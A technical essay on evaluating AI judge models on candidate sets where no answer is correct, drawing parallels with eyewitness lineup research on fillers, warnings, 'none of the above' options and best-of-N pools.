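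The distance between the wrong answers and the correct one also affected the result. In 50 stock problems, Jev rejected 20% of answer-absent sets when the candidates were within 5 of the correct number, and 88% when they were 195 to 200 away. Similarly, witnesses in the experiments by Smith and colleagues rejected lineups more often when the members looked little like the culprit. The native true/false check showed the opposite trend, with rejections falling from 100% for the near answers to 84% for the far ones. A test that used only answers far from the correct number would have missed most of the weakness in the menu format.

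Changing the name of the reject option made little difference. Jev rejected 9% of the arithmetic sets when the option was called "Other" and 6% when it was called "None of the above". The name was worth testing because *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) reports that models of this type can follow an option's name instead of the definition attached to it.

A change to the decision rule worked much better. Jev usually gave None more probability in answer-absent sets than in answer-present ones, but None seldom had a higher probability than the most plausible wrong number. Zhong and colleagues used 20 separate problems to choose a cut-off, and rejected the set whenever None had a probability of at least 3%. On the 100 test problems, correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, while correct picks fell only from 99% to 97%.

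For purchase totals, the same cut-off raised rejections from 24% to 79% but lowered correct picks from 94% to 86%. Time calculations needed a cut-off of 13% and counting problems needed 9%, so a value tuned on one task may not suit another. Zhong and colleagues gave equal weight to sets with and without a correct answer, which a developer would change if one error mattered more than the other.

An overly lenient criterion doesn't quite explain Jev's results. Moving a criterion should leave d′ unchanged, but d′ is about 0.85 under the original rule and 2.7 with the cut-off, if correct picks stand in for all acceptances in answer-present sets. The original rule may lose information because it checks only whether None beats the best candidate, or equal-width bell curves may describe Jev's probabilities badly.

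The candidate sets did not cause the errors, since Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers, got every answer-present and answer-absent set right on both arithmetic and purchase totals.

Jev's 7% does not estimate how often judges in general reject, because it comes from one model on artificial problems with exact answers and three candidates. Unlike Jev, most judges can also write out their working. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed the first 28 papers on Jev and similar models and found that all the studies of Jev itself covered essentially one version within one week, so nobody yet knew whether its behaviour would be stable across versions.

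Still, other models sometimes make the same mistakes as Jev. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev on marking work against a list of criteria. On the errors Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the verdicts from language-model judges matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. Those tasks were different from arithmetic, where Qwen made none of Jev's errors. But the arithmetic result shows that a model can select the correct answer 99% of the time and still almost never reject a set that lacks one. A developer who tested only selection would have missed this failure.

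### "None of the above" in older models

Models that write text have made the same error, though the two broadest tests used models that are now old. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models from 2024 simple sums with two wrong answers and no reject option, and told them to reply only with A or B. A model earned credit if it pointed out that neither answer was correct or gave the right answer anyway. The control questions had one correct and one wrong option.

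| Model | Control | Warned that both may be wrong | No hint | Told to choose regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 28% | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |

A model that scores 0% here may have noticed that neither answer was correct and still obeyed the instruction to reply with A or B. Góral and colleagues tested this by replacing the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still consistently picked one. They are very unlikely to have mistaken a noun for a sum, so obedience probably explains much of their behaviour. The paired test therefore needs a reject option, which lets a judge decline without disobeying.

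Some of the obedience seems to come from training. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B, before any instruction or preference training, scored 99% without a hint, and the version trained on human preferences scored 16%. But DeepSeekMath-7B scored 92% as a base model, 12% after instruction training and 100% after further training on human preferences, so preference training doesn't always lower the score.

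People behaved similarly. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. The volunteers averaged 26.5 on the ordinary questions and caught an average of 2.02 of the three trick questions, but 14 of them caught none. Given that average, at least 29 must have caught all three. It seems that most people either checked for a missing answer throughout or never did.

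Tam and colleagues did include a reject option. They tested 28 models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". They summarise the loss of accuracy as 30–50% across models. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, accuracy stayed close to normal. The models often failed to choose the option when it was right, but its presence alone didn't confuse them. Tam and colleagues cite Wells's eyewitness research as a parallel.

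Their models' scores fell least in mathematics and most in subjects such as business ethics, whereas Jev failed on arithmetic and succeeded on refund rules. Written working may explain the difference. Tam and colleagues had every model reason step by step, and a model that calculates 641 first can then check whether 641 is among the options. In business ethics there is often nothing to calculate, so the model has to weigh the options against each other. Jev writes out no steps for either kind of question. Góral and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning greatly improved their models' scores, which supports this explanation, but nobody has tested it on Jev.

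Training a model on questions with the correct answer removed can improve its accuracy on those questions but reduce it when the answer is present. Tam and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on such questions, using pairs of right and wrong responses. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a wrong option. The average of the two improved, so the training did more than make the model more likely to reject every other option. But a developer who tested the model only on answer-absent sets would see the 29-point gain and miss the 9-point loss.

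### Two copies of the same answer

A quicker check, which needs no known answers, is to have the judge compare an answer with an exact copy of itself. The only sensible verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls any other verdict "dark current", after the signal that a light detector gives in the dark.

Two Qwen models judged 102 pairs, each made up of an answer from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for judges and reward models, and a copy of that answer. Each model judged every pair once under neutral instructions and once under strict ones, and never preferred one copy over the other. Zero errors in 102 trials is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. When Usami and colleagues repeated the test on other models, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of the copies in 2 of 102 cases under neutral instructions.

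A judge could pass by calling every comparison a tie, so Usami and colleagues separately tested whether the judges picked the answer that the benchmark marks as better. Qwen2.5-32B did so in 82.4% of comparisons under neutral instructions and 58.8% under strict ones. With the strict instructions, its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 comparisons and its wrong picks fell from 35 to 16, which is roughly what one would expect from a stricter criterion. It had perfect scores on the identical answers under both sets of instructions.

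Exact copies may also be too easy a test. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical answers. Usami and colleagues then gave it 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements. It named a winner every time, and for 58 of the pairs it chose the same position after they swapped the order. It also named a winner in all 80 comparisons between two blank answers, though a developer should probably filter out blank answers before judging.

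A more basic limitation of the identical-answer test is that it can't show whether a judge will reject a wrong answer. Two copies of a wrong answer deserve a tie, just as two copies of a correct one do, and a tie doesn't reject either copy. The test can expose a judge that invents differences, but testing for rejection requires an answer-absent set.

Usami and colleagues also show why a developer should break down results by type of question. In a larger run on 485 questions, a Qwen3.5 model under strict instructions agreed with the benchmark in about 80% of comparisons and passed the overall test. But on questions that required following precise instructions, it agreed in only 38% of them.

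### Detecting absence or declining to guess

A high rate of correct rejection can mislead, because a judge may reject a set without recognising that the correct answer is missing. Eyewitness researchers have the same problem with witnesses, and one way to address it is the two-high-threshold model. Winter, Menne and colleagues (2022) describe this model with four probabilities in *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model*.

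When the culprit is present, the witness detects and picks him with probability dP. If detection fails, the witness picks the suspect with probability b because he stands out from the fillers. If neither happens, the witness guesses with probability g, choosing any member of the lineup with equal chance, and otherwise rejects the lineup.

When the culprit is absent, the witness detects this with probability dA and rejects the lineup. If not, b and g work as before, and they have the same values because the witness doesn't know which kind of lineup it is. A correct rejection can therefore come about in two ways:

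correct rejections = dA + (1 − dA)(1 − b)(1 − g)

The first term is detection, and the rest comes from witnesses who detected nothing and did not guess. A researcher needs the number of suspect picks, filler picks and rejections for both kinds of lineup to separate the two. Once the total for each kind of lineup is fixed, only four of those six counts can vary independently, which is just enough to estimate four probabilities.

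In one experiment by Winter and colleagues, participants watched a video of football hooligans attacking a rival fan and then viewed several lineups of six faces. Those who watched the long version of the video and saw all six faces in each lineup at once gave these responses.

| | Suspect | Filler | No one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present (382 lineups) | 147 | 94 | 141 |
| Culprit absent (382 lineups) | 38 | 138 | 206 |

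The witnesses correctly rejected 54% of the culprit-absent lineups, but they also rejected 37% of the lineups that contained the culprit, so a rejection didn't necessarily mean they knew he was absent. The model's estimates were 0.45 for selection by guessing (g), and only 0.03 each for biased selection (b) and for detecting the culprit's absence (dA). With these values, the formula gives a rejection rate for culprit-absent lineups of 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.55, or about 55%. Only 3 of those 55 percentage points come from detecting the culprit's absence.

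In another experiment, Winter and colleagues made the culprit's absence obvious by giving everyone in the culprit-absent lineups a large birthmark that the culprits didn't have. This raised dA, the probability that a witness detects the culprit's absence. But Menne, Winter and colleagues (2022) reanalysed published data in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* and found that, in most of the data sets, dA was considerably lower than dP, the probability that a witness detects the culprit's presence.

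A developer can apply the same reasoning to a judge, but only by analogy, since none of the model studies above does so. An ordinary candidate set has no suspect, so the developer can't estimate b without tracking one particular wrong answer, such as the one that replaced the correct answer. If no wrong candidate stands out, b is zero and the calculation is simple. Here are two invented judges choosing among four candidates.

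| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| Answer present: correct pick | 65% | 88% |
| Answer present: wrong pick | 15% | 9% |
| Answer present: rejection | 20% | 3% |
| Answer absent: rejection | 50% | 50% |
| Estimated g | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Estimated dA | 0 | 0.38 |

When a set of four candidates contains the correct answer, three quarters of guesses are wrong. Judge C's 15% of wrong picks therefore imply that it guessed in 20% of these sets. It rejected another 20%, so it guessed half the time when it didn't detect the correct answer. C's 50% rejection rate on answer-absent sets is what we would expect from a judge that guesses this often and never detects that the answer is missing.

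Judge D picked a wrong candidate in 9% of the sets that contained the correct answer, which implies that it guessed in 12% of them. It rejected another 3%, so when it didn't recognise the correct answer, it guessed four times out of five. If it could never tell that the correct answer was missing, it would reject only 20% of answer-absent sets. It rejected 50%, and the extra 30 points are evidence that it sometimes recognised that every candidate was wrong.

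The estimate of g depends on mistakes in answer-present sets, and a very accurate judge makes few of them. Jev made one mistake on 100 arithmetic problems, far too few to estimate g, so a developer would need harder problems or many more like these. The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally likely to choose any of the wrong candidates, which is seldom true.

A deeper objection is to the assumption that detection either happens or doesn't. Signal detection theory instead assumes graded evidence, and Jev's probabilities for None look graded. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the evidence on memory contradicts all-or-nothing detection, though others have fitted both kinds of model successfully. They treat the assumption as a simplification and judge it by its usefulness.

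Their other main limitation matters less for judges. Each participant saw only four lineups, so Winter and colleagues could estimate the probabilities for groups but not for individual witnesses. A developer can run thousands of paired sets through one judge and estimate the probabilities for that judge alone.

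## Assembling the candidates: fillers, similarity and number

The error rates in a paired test depend on the wrong candidates as well as the judge. Police have the same concern when they assemble a lineup, since they choose everyone except the suspect. These other people, called fillers, keep the suspect from standing out and attract some of the picks of witnesses who are guessing.

The police also know that a witness who picks a filler has made a mistake. APS reports combined results from 11 field studies covering 6,734 real lineups. Witnesses picked the suspect in about 41% of them, a filler in 24% and no one in 35%. So 37% of the witnesses who picked someone were certainly wrong. If every member of those lineups had been a suspect, the police couldn't have recognised any of these picks as errors.

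Fillers absorb guesses, but that probably isn't the only reason lineups work better than showing the witness the suspect alone. Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, tested this explanation with the WITNESS model. Fillers gave lineups an advantage in the model, but a smaller one than in the experimental data. Another theory is that seeing several faces helps witnesses notice and ignore the features all the faces share.

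Fillers do little good if the suspect looks visibly different from them. In *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias*, Jones, Katzman and Kovera (2024) showed participants a mock crime committed by a Black man with either more or less typically African features. Participants picked the suspect more often when the fillers didn't share his type of features. Jones and colleagues call this suspect bias, because it moves picks from the fillers to the suspect whether he is guilty or innocent. Candidate answers can also stand out for reasons unrelated to correctness, as Remeli and Hardt's test with repeated text showed.

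### Matching the description or the suspect

Police can choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit or fillers who look like the suspect. Wells and colleagues recommended using the description in 1998, and Pennekamp and colleagues still list this among the most important recommendations. But *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups* (Colloff, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports that US police more often match fillers to the suspect, and that as many as a third of departments try to make the fillers look as much like him as possible.

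Choosing fillers for their resemblance to the suspect causes a problem when the suspect is guilty, because fillers who closely resemble him also resemble the person the witness remembers. *Lineup fairness* (Carlson et al., 2019) compared this method with choosing fillers by description, using 1,965 participants who had watched a video of a man grabbing a woman's purse. With fillers chosen by description, 57% of participants picked the culprit from one lineup and 58% from another, compared with only 38% when fillers were chosen by resemblance.

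Participants picked an innocent suspect from 21% of the description-based lineups and 16% of the resemblance-based ones. Most of the difference came from one description-based lineup, in which 33% picked the innocent suspect. Without it, the description-based figure is 17%. Carlson and colleagues couldn't explain that lineup's high rate. Undergraduates had checked the lineups beforehand by choosing the member who best fitted the description, and this lineup had scored as the fairest of the four description-based, culprit-absent ones. A set of candidates can therefore pass a check for balance and still contain one member that is picked far too often.

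Colloff and colleagues went further and proposed fillers who fit the description but otherwise look unlike the suspect. They reason from a simple model in which a face has 20 features, each with five possible settings, and the witness describes five of the features. The culprit matches the witness's memory on all 20. A filler chosen by description matches on those five and, by chance, on about three of the other 15, or about eight in all.

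In their worked examples with a guilty suspect, fillers chosen to look like him match the witness's memory on 13 features, and fillers chosen to look unlike him match on five. The culprit matches on seven more features than the similar fillers and 15 more than the dissimilar ones.

If the suspect is innocent, choosing fillers who look like or unlike him shouldn't change how well they match the culprit on average. Suppose there are five equally common eye colours, and the culprit has blue eyes but the witness didn't mention them. An innocent suspect has blue eyes a fifth of the time, so fillers chosen to share his eye colour do too. Fillers chosen to have a different eye colour never have blue eyes when the suspect does, but they have them a quarter of the time when he doesn't, because four colours remain. Their overall chance of having blue eyes is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is also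 a fifth.

Colloff and colleagues tested these predictions with 10,559 participants who watched a video of a laptop theft. In a second experiment, with 9,173 participants, they chose fillers who resembled the culprit even when the lineup contained an innocent suspect.

| Fillers chosen by | Resemblance | Culprit picked | Innocent suspect picked | Filler picked, culprit absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
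| Resemblance to the suspect | Low | 64% | 5% | 32% |
| | Medium | 61% | 5% | 29% |
| | High | 52% | 5% | 39% |
| Resemblance to the culprit | Low | 62% | 10% | 23% |
| | Medium | 59% | 5% | 32% |
| | High | 49% | 3% | 43% |

In the first experiment, fillers who looked unlike the suspect raised correct picks by 12 points compared with similar fillers, and the innocent suspect was no more likely to be picked. In the second, the innocent suspect was much more likely to be picked when the fillers looked unlike the culprit, because he was then often the best match in the lineup.

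Police can't choose fillers as in the second experiment, since they don't know what the culprit looks like if their suspect is innocent. Many earlier researchers chose fillers that way anyway, which may help explain why low-similarity fillers led to far more picks of both guilty and innocent suspects in *The effect of suspect-filler similarity on eyewitness identification decisions*, a meta-analysis by Fitzgerald, Price and colleagues (2013). The meta-analysis found no reliable difference in culprit picks between moderate and high similarity, although Colloff and colleagues later found one of about nine points.

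The advice to use dissimilar fillers is still tentative. Colloff and colleagues used one crime video and an innocent suspect of average resemblance to the culprit. Their simulations predict that dissimilar fillers would put an innocent look-alike at greater risk of being misidentified. The researchers don't think the results should change police practice yet.

It's also unclear whether a suspect who stands out makes witnesses more willing to pick anyone. In *The Effect of Lineup Member Similarity on Recognition Accuracy*, Flowe and Ebbesen (2006) found more picks, and more false ones, when the fillers looked unlike the face that participants had studied. They suggest that participants lowered their criterion for making a pick because the task looked easy. But Smith and colleagues found more rejections of biased lineups. In the second experiment by Colloff and colleagues, participants rejected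 67% of culprit-absent lineups when the fillers looked unlike the culprit and 53% when they looked like him. Flowe and Ebbesen used hairless, computer-generated faces, so I would give their result less weight for real lineups.

A developer who builds test sets does know the correct answer, so the second experiment is the closer parallel. Wrong answers near the correct one should be harder to reject, as they were for Jev in arithmetic. Another experiment by Carlson and colleagues shows how large the effect can be with faces. Participants picked someone from a culprit-absent lineup of computer-generated faces 72% of the time when the faces differed in only one feature, 35% when they differed in two, and 19% when they differed in three. A judge's false-acceptance rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports how close the wrong answers were to the correct one.

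### A suspect found by searching thousands of faces

Police sometimes find a suspect by running face-recognition software on an image from a surveillance video. The software compares the image with a gallery of driving-licence or booking photographs and ranks the closest matches. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, the top match is an innocent person who looks like him, and a larger gallery will usually contain a closer look-alike.

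*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a person appears in a lineup. Its 104 participants made 622 lineup decisions. Before each decision, they learned a man's face by sorting photographs of him from those of other men. After a short break, they saw six photographs, one at a time. Five were fillers, and the sixth was either the man himself or his closest match from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs of other people.

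| Sixth photograph | Picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Closest match from 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Closest match from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Closest match from 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the largest gallery, participants picked someone from 62.5% of the lineups, compared with 40.4% and 42.8% for the smaller galleries. The 62.5% wasn't significantly different from the 69.6% for lineups that included the man himself. The software's similarity scores for the look-alikes rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41 as the galleries grew, while their similarity to the fillers hardly changed.

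The experiment is good evidence that a close look-alike is dangerous, but weaker evidence about gallery size. It used only eight men's faces, and the 24,000-photograph gallery appeared only in a second phase, which replaced two of the original six faces. The statistical tests also treat the 622 decisions as independent, although each participant made about six. Argueta and colleagues' conclusion that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their wrong picks has thin support. Average confidence among those who picked someone was 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 out of 10 for the three galleries, and only the difference between the last two was significant.

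Real searches are much larger. Argueta and colleagues cite the case of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested in Michigan after a search of about 49 million photographs. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against him.

Some systems for choosing answers have a similar structure. A model generates many answers, a reward model shortlists those with the highest scores, and a judge picks from the shortlist. If every answer is wrong, the shortlist contains the highest-scoring wrong answers, which makes the judge's task harder than if the shortlist had been drawn at random.

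A better reward model may make the judge's job harder. Argueta and colleagues describe a study by Eden Clothier and colleagues in which examiners compared a face with the top matches from older and newer software. The newer software was more accurate, but its lists contained more convincing non-matches. With those lists, examiners made fewer correct selections when the person was present and fewer correct rejections when the person was absent. This is only a parallel, since the examiners were people comparing photographs, but it suggests testing a judge on shortlisted wrong answers and supporting its choice with evidence that wasn't used to make the shortlist, such as the result of running code.

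### When every candidate is a suspect

Some police departments have put several suspects in one lineup with no fillers. Eyewitness researchers call this an all-suspect lineup, as opposed to the usual single-suspect lineup. If a witness picks an innocent person from an all-suspect lineup, the pick counts against that person, and police can't tell from the lineup that it was a mistake.

Adding suspects can also help, because it can make the culprit more likely to be in the lineup. In the experiment tabulated in the first section, witnesses picked the culprit from 64% of target-present lineups and someone else from 15%, and they picked someone from 40% of target-absent lineups. The table applies these rates to three invented cases, assuming that innocent suspects are no more likely to be picked than fillers.

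| Lineup of six | Chance the culprit is present | An innocent suspect is picked | Share of suspect picks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suspect with a 15% chance of guilt, five fillers | 15% | 6% | 63% |
| Six suspects, each with a 15% chance | 90% | 18% | 77% |
| One suspect with a 15% chance, five with 3% each | 30% | 33% | 37% |

A pick is more likely to be right in the second case than in the first, even though the lineup is three times as likely to incriminate an innocent person. In the third case, replacing the fillers with weak suspects makes a pick less likely to be right and the lineup more likely to incriminate an innocent person. So the value of an all-suspect lineup depends on how much the extra suspects raise the chance that the culprit is present.

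A best-of-N pool is an all-suspect lineup. It has no fillers known to be wrong, so we can't tell from the judge's pick alone when it is wrong. Extra answers help if they raise coverage, but they add little on problems the model fails every time.

Eyewitness researchers have suggested two replacements for the all-suspect lineup. Police can mix fillers in with the suspects, or first show the witness a blank lineup, as Wells did in his staged-theft experiment. A developer could adapt either method by using answers already known to be wrong.

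### Planting wrong answers

Suppose a developer adds two planted wrong answers to each set of eight generated ones and runs the judge on 1,000 questions. The judge picks 60 of the 2,000 planted answers, or 3%. If it is about as likely to pick each wrong generated answer, it picks one on at most about 8 × 3% = 24% of the questions. The true figure is lower if some of the eight are correct. The developer gets this estimate without knowing the correct answer to any question.

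The estimate depends on planted and generated errors being equally tempting. Lineup experiments show how far off it can be when they aren't, because researchers know who the innocent suspect is. In the table below, the estimate is the rate of filler picks divided by five, which is how often witnesses would be expected to pick an innocent suspect no more tempting than the average filler.

| Target-absent lineups | Estimate from filler picks | Actual picks of the innocent suspect |
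|---|---|---|
| Colloff and colleagues, fillers unlike the culprit | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| Colloff and colleagues, fillers moderately like the culprit | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| Colloff and colleagues, fillers like the culprit | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Argueta and colleagues, look-alike from 24,000 photographs | 8.5% | 20.2% |

The estimate was less than half the true rate when the fillers were too easy to dismiss, and more than double it when they were too tempting. Methods that use suspect and filler picks to estimate how many real lineups contain the culprit have the same problem. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects are in police lineups* reports accurate estimates from one such method, but the tests used fair lineups, in which the suspect didn't stand out.

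Planted answers are likely to be too easy to reject. Generated errors usually come from plausible mistakes that the judge may also be prone to make. But the judge could notice a planted error without solving the problem if, for example, it was made by changing a number or borrowing an answer to another question. If generated errors were more tempting than planted ones by as much as the look-alikes were in the last row, the developer's 24% would be about 57%.

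Harder planted answers are difficult to obtain because the developer has to know that they are wrong without knowing what is right. For programming tasks, the developer can use an attempt that failed a test, but many other questions have no such check. The developer can instead compare how often the judge picks planted and generated errors on questions with known answers, then use that ratio to correct the estimate. The correction will be too small if the judge is more likely to pick generated errors on the questions that are hardest for the system, which are also the most likely to have no correct candidate.

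Planted answers also let the system catch individual wrong verdicts, because it can withhold the answer whenever the judge picks a planted one. With two planted answers among ten candidates, this catches only a fifth of random guesses, whereas five fillers in a lineup of six catch five-sixths. To catch half, the developer needs as many planted answers as generated ones.

The closest copy of a police lineup would test each generated answer separately against five planted ones. Eight answers would take eight runs, and a judge that guessed every time would have a 77% chance of picking at least one generated answer (1 − (5/6)⁸ = 0.77). A blank set adds just one run, in which the developer shows the judge only planted answers to the question. If the judge accepts one, the developer distrusts its verdict on the real set. These uses of planted answers rest on analogy with lineups and need testing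 on the judge in question.

### How the number of candidates changes the risk

Adding fillers to a police lineup reduces picks of innocent suspects but also makes guilty ones harder to identify. *A meta-analysis of lineup size effects on eyewitness identification* (2021) found both effects when it combined 14 experiments with 17,088 participants. If incriminating an innocent person is ten times as bad as missing the culprit, larger lineups are the better choice unless the suspect is very likely to be guilty.

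Adding answers to a best-of-N pool has the opposite effect on false acceptances, because each added answer is another suspect. Face examiners who search a list of software matches are in a similar position. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment by Rebecca Heyer and colleagues in which professional examiners worked with lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. Longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications.

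When a judge can reject candidates individually, its risk of a false acceptance grows with the number it examines. If it wrongly accepts each wrong answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is 5%, the risk for the whole set is 34% with eight answers and 81% with 32. To keep that risk at 5%, the judge would need an error rate per answer of about 0.64% with eight answers and 0.16% with 32.

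Errors on the same question are rarely independent. If a judge shares the misconception behind one wrong answer, it will probably accept other answers that contain it. The table compares three judges with an average error rate of 5% per answer. The second wrongly accepts 41% of the answers to 10% of the questions and 1% of the answers to the rest. The third accepts every wrong answer to 5% of the questions and none to the others.

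| Wrong answers in the set | Independent errors | Errors concentrated on a tenth of questions | All-or-nothing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| 16 | 56% | 23% | 5% |
| 32 | 81% | 35% | 5% |

Correlated errors reduce the share of sets with a false acceptance, but they concentrate the failures on certain questions. With eight answers, the second judge accepts a wrong one on nearly 99% of its bad questions. Duplicate answers have a similar effect. If eight attempts produce only three different wrong answers, and the judge always treats identical answers alike, it has three chances to make a mistake, and the risk of a false acceptance is 14%.

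The 5% may also be too low if the developer averaged over all wrong answers, including those to easy questions, because answer-absent sets come mostly from hard questions. It's safer to measure the error rate on answer-absent sets of the size the system will use.

Adding answers can still be worthwhile if it turns enough answer-absent sets into answer-present ones. Suppose coverage rises from 52% with eight answers to 65% with 32. With independent errors at 5%, the share of all questions where the judge accepts an answer from an answer-absent set rises from about 16% to 28%. With the all-or-nothing judge, that share falls from 2.4% to about 1.8%.

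Larger pools can cause trouble even when they contain correct answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain this by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln n)

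The highest score tends to come from the group with the higher mean when there are few answers, and from the group with the wider spread when there are many. Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. By this rough formula, when n is 8, the highest correct score is about 5.0 and the highest wrong score is about 4.1, so a correct answer wins. When n is 1,000, they are about 6.7 and 7.4, so a wrong answer wins. The two scores are equal at about n = 90.

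Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model, with 10,000 answers per pair. They scored the answers with several highly ranked reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as the pool grew.

They also devised a way to stop generating answers before accuracy declines. It fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the higher one as correct answers and the lower one as wrong answers, and estimates when the lower group will overtake the higher one. With the reward model most prone to the problem, this improved accuracy on the affected data and needed fewer answers. But the method assumes that the higher-scoring group is correct. In an answer-absent set both groups are wrong, so stopping early only changes which wrong answer the system returns.

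## What the judge is told and what is kept from it

A witness who believes the culprit must be in the lineup has a good reason to pick the closest match. The police can remove that reason by telling the witness beforehand that the culprit may or may not be present.

### The warning and its cost

Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine tested such a warning in 1981 with witnesses to a staged crime. As Wells and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers led some witnesses to believe that the culprit was in the lineup and gave them a form without a none-of-the-above option. They told the others that he might not be there and gave them a form with that option. When the culprit was absent, 78% of the unwarned witnesses picked someone, compared with 33% of the warned ones. When he was present, 87% of the warned witnesses still identified him.

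The warning and the extra option changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. There have been many similar experiments, though. The National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* gives averages that the psychologist Nancy Steblay compiled in 2013 from 16 experiments with about 3,200 witnesses.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit absent: picks anyone | 70% | 43% |
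| Culprit absent: picks the innocent suspect | 40% | 19% |
| Culprit present: picks the culprit | 59% | 54% |
| Culprit present: picks a filler | 26% | 15% |

Steblay's earlier meta-analysis, from 1997, found no loss of correct identifications when witnesses were warned. That was surprising, because a more cautious witness should pick everyone less often, including the culprit. In 2005, Steven Clark reanalyzed the same experiments in *A Re-examination of the Effects of Biased Lineup Instructions in Eyewitness Identification* and found clear evidence that unwarned witnesses make more correct identifications. Steblay's later averages are consistent with this, showing a loss of five points.

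The averages in the table don't settle whether the warning helps witnesses notice that the culprit is missing or only makes them more cautious, because they may come from different mixes of experiments. If we count picks of anyone, d′ is 0.51 without the warning and 0.67 with it, while c moves from −0.78 to −0.16. On this measure, the warning mainly makes very lenient witnesses less lenient. If we count only picks of the suspect, d′ roughly doubles, from 0.48 to 0.98.

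The warning can improve accuracy even if it only makes witnesses more cautious. With equal numbers of culprit-present and culprit-absent lineups, the share of witnesses who either pick the culprit or correctly reject the lineup rises from 44.5% to 55.5% with the warning. Unwarned witnesses choose someone so readily that added caution prevents more errors than it causes. Clark, in *Blackstone and the Balance of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, argues that a stricter criterion exchanges one kind of error for another without making witnesses more accurate overall, but that depends on how readily they chose before.

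Suppose the police run 1,000 lineups and 35% contain the culprit, as Wixted and Mickes estimated for Houston. The warning would result in about 18 fewer correct identifications. It would also prevent about 137 identifications of innocent suspects based on the averages in the table, or about 29 if false picks were spread evenly across six lineup members. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that standard, the warning is justified on either estimate.

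### A picture of nobody

The police can also give witnesses something to pick when they don't see the culprit. One such option, the "wildcard", is a black silhouette with a question mark, placed among the photographs. Zajac and Karageorge introduced it for child witnesses in 2009. Children who had the card correctly rejected more target-absent lineups, and the card didn't affect their accuracy when the culprit was present. Earlier experiments with similar cards had found no clear benefit, but they were too small to rule one out.

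Adults seem to gain less. Among 70 students who saw target-absent lineups, 51% of those with the card rejected the lineup, compared with 46% of those without it, a difference of about two people. All of them had heard the warning, and the students without the card had a "not here" box on their form, so the card only made an existing option more visible.

Adding an option can also backfire. When Pozzulo and Lindsay added "I don't know" to the choices for children aged 10 to 14, the children picked someone more often, whether or not the culprit was in the lineup.

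A developer can similarly list "none of these" as one of the lettered candidates or mention it only in the instructions. The evidence from children is a reason to test listing it, though a model reads the whole prompt and may not need the reminder.

### Telling a model that every option may be wrong

Malpass and Devine changed both the instruction and whether witnesses could abstain at the same time. When Kim and Jung removed the correct answer, they varied only the instruction and always let their models abstain.

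They started with 1,237 mathematics questions, mostly beyond school level, that had ten options each. They dropped 47 because the marked answer appeared to be wrong and 72 because another option might also be correct. Removing these questions lowered one model's apparent rate of wrong choices (Gemini 3.0 Flash) from 13.0% on the full set to 9.1% on the remaining 1,118.

Every prompt stated a scoring rule, usually 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One version added only that the model should maximise its expected score. Another had an instruction to abstain if unsure. The third included the sentence "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN."

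The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three runs with the correct option present.

| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
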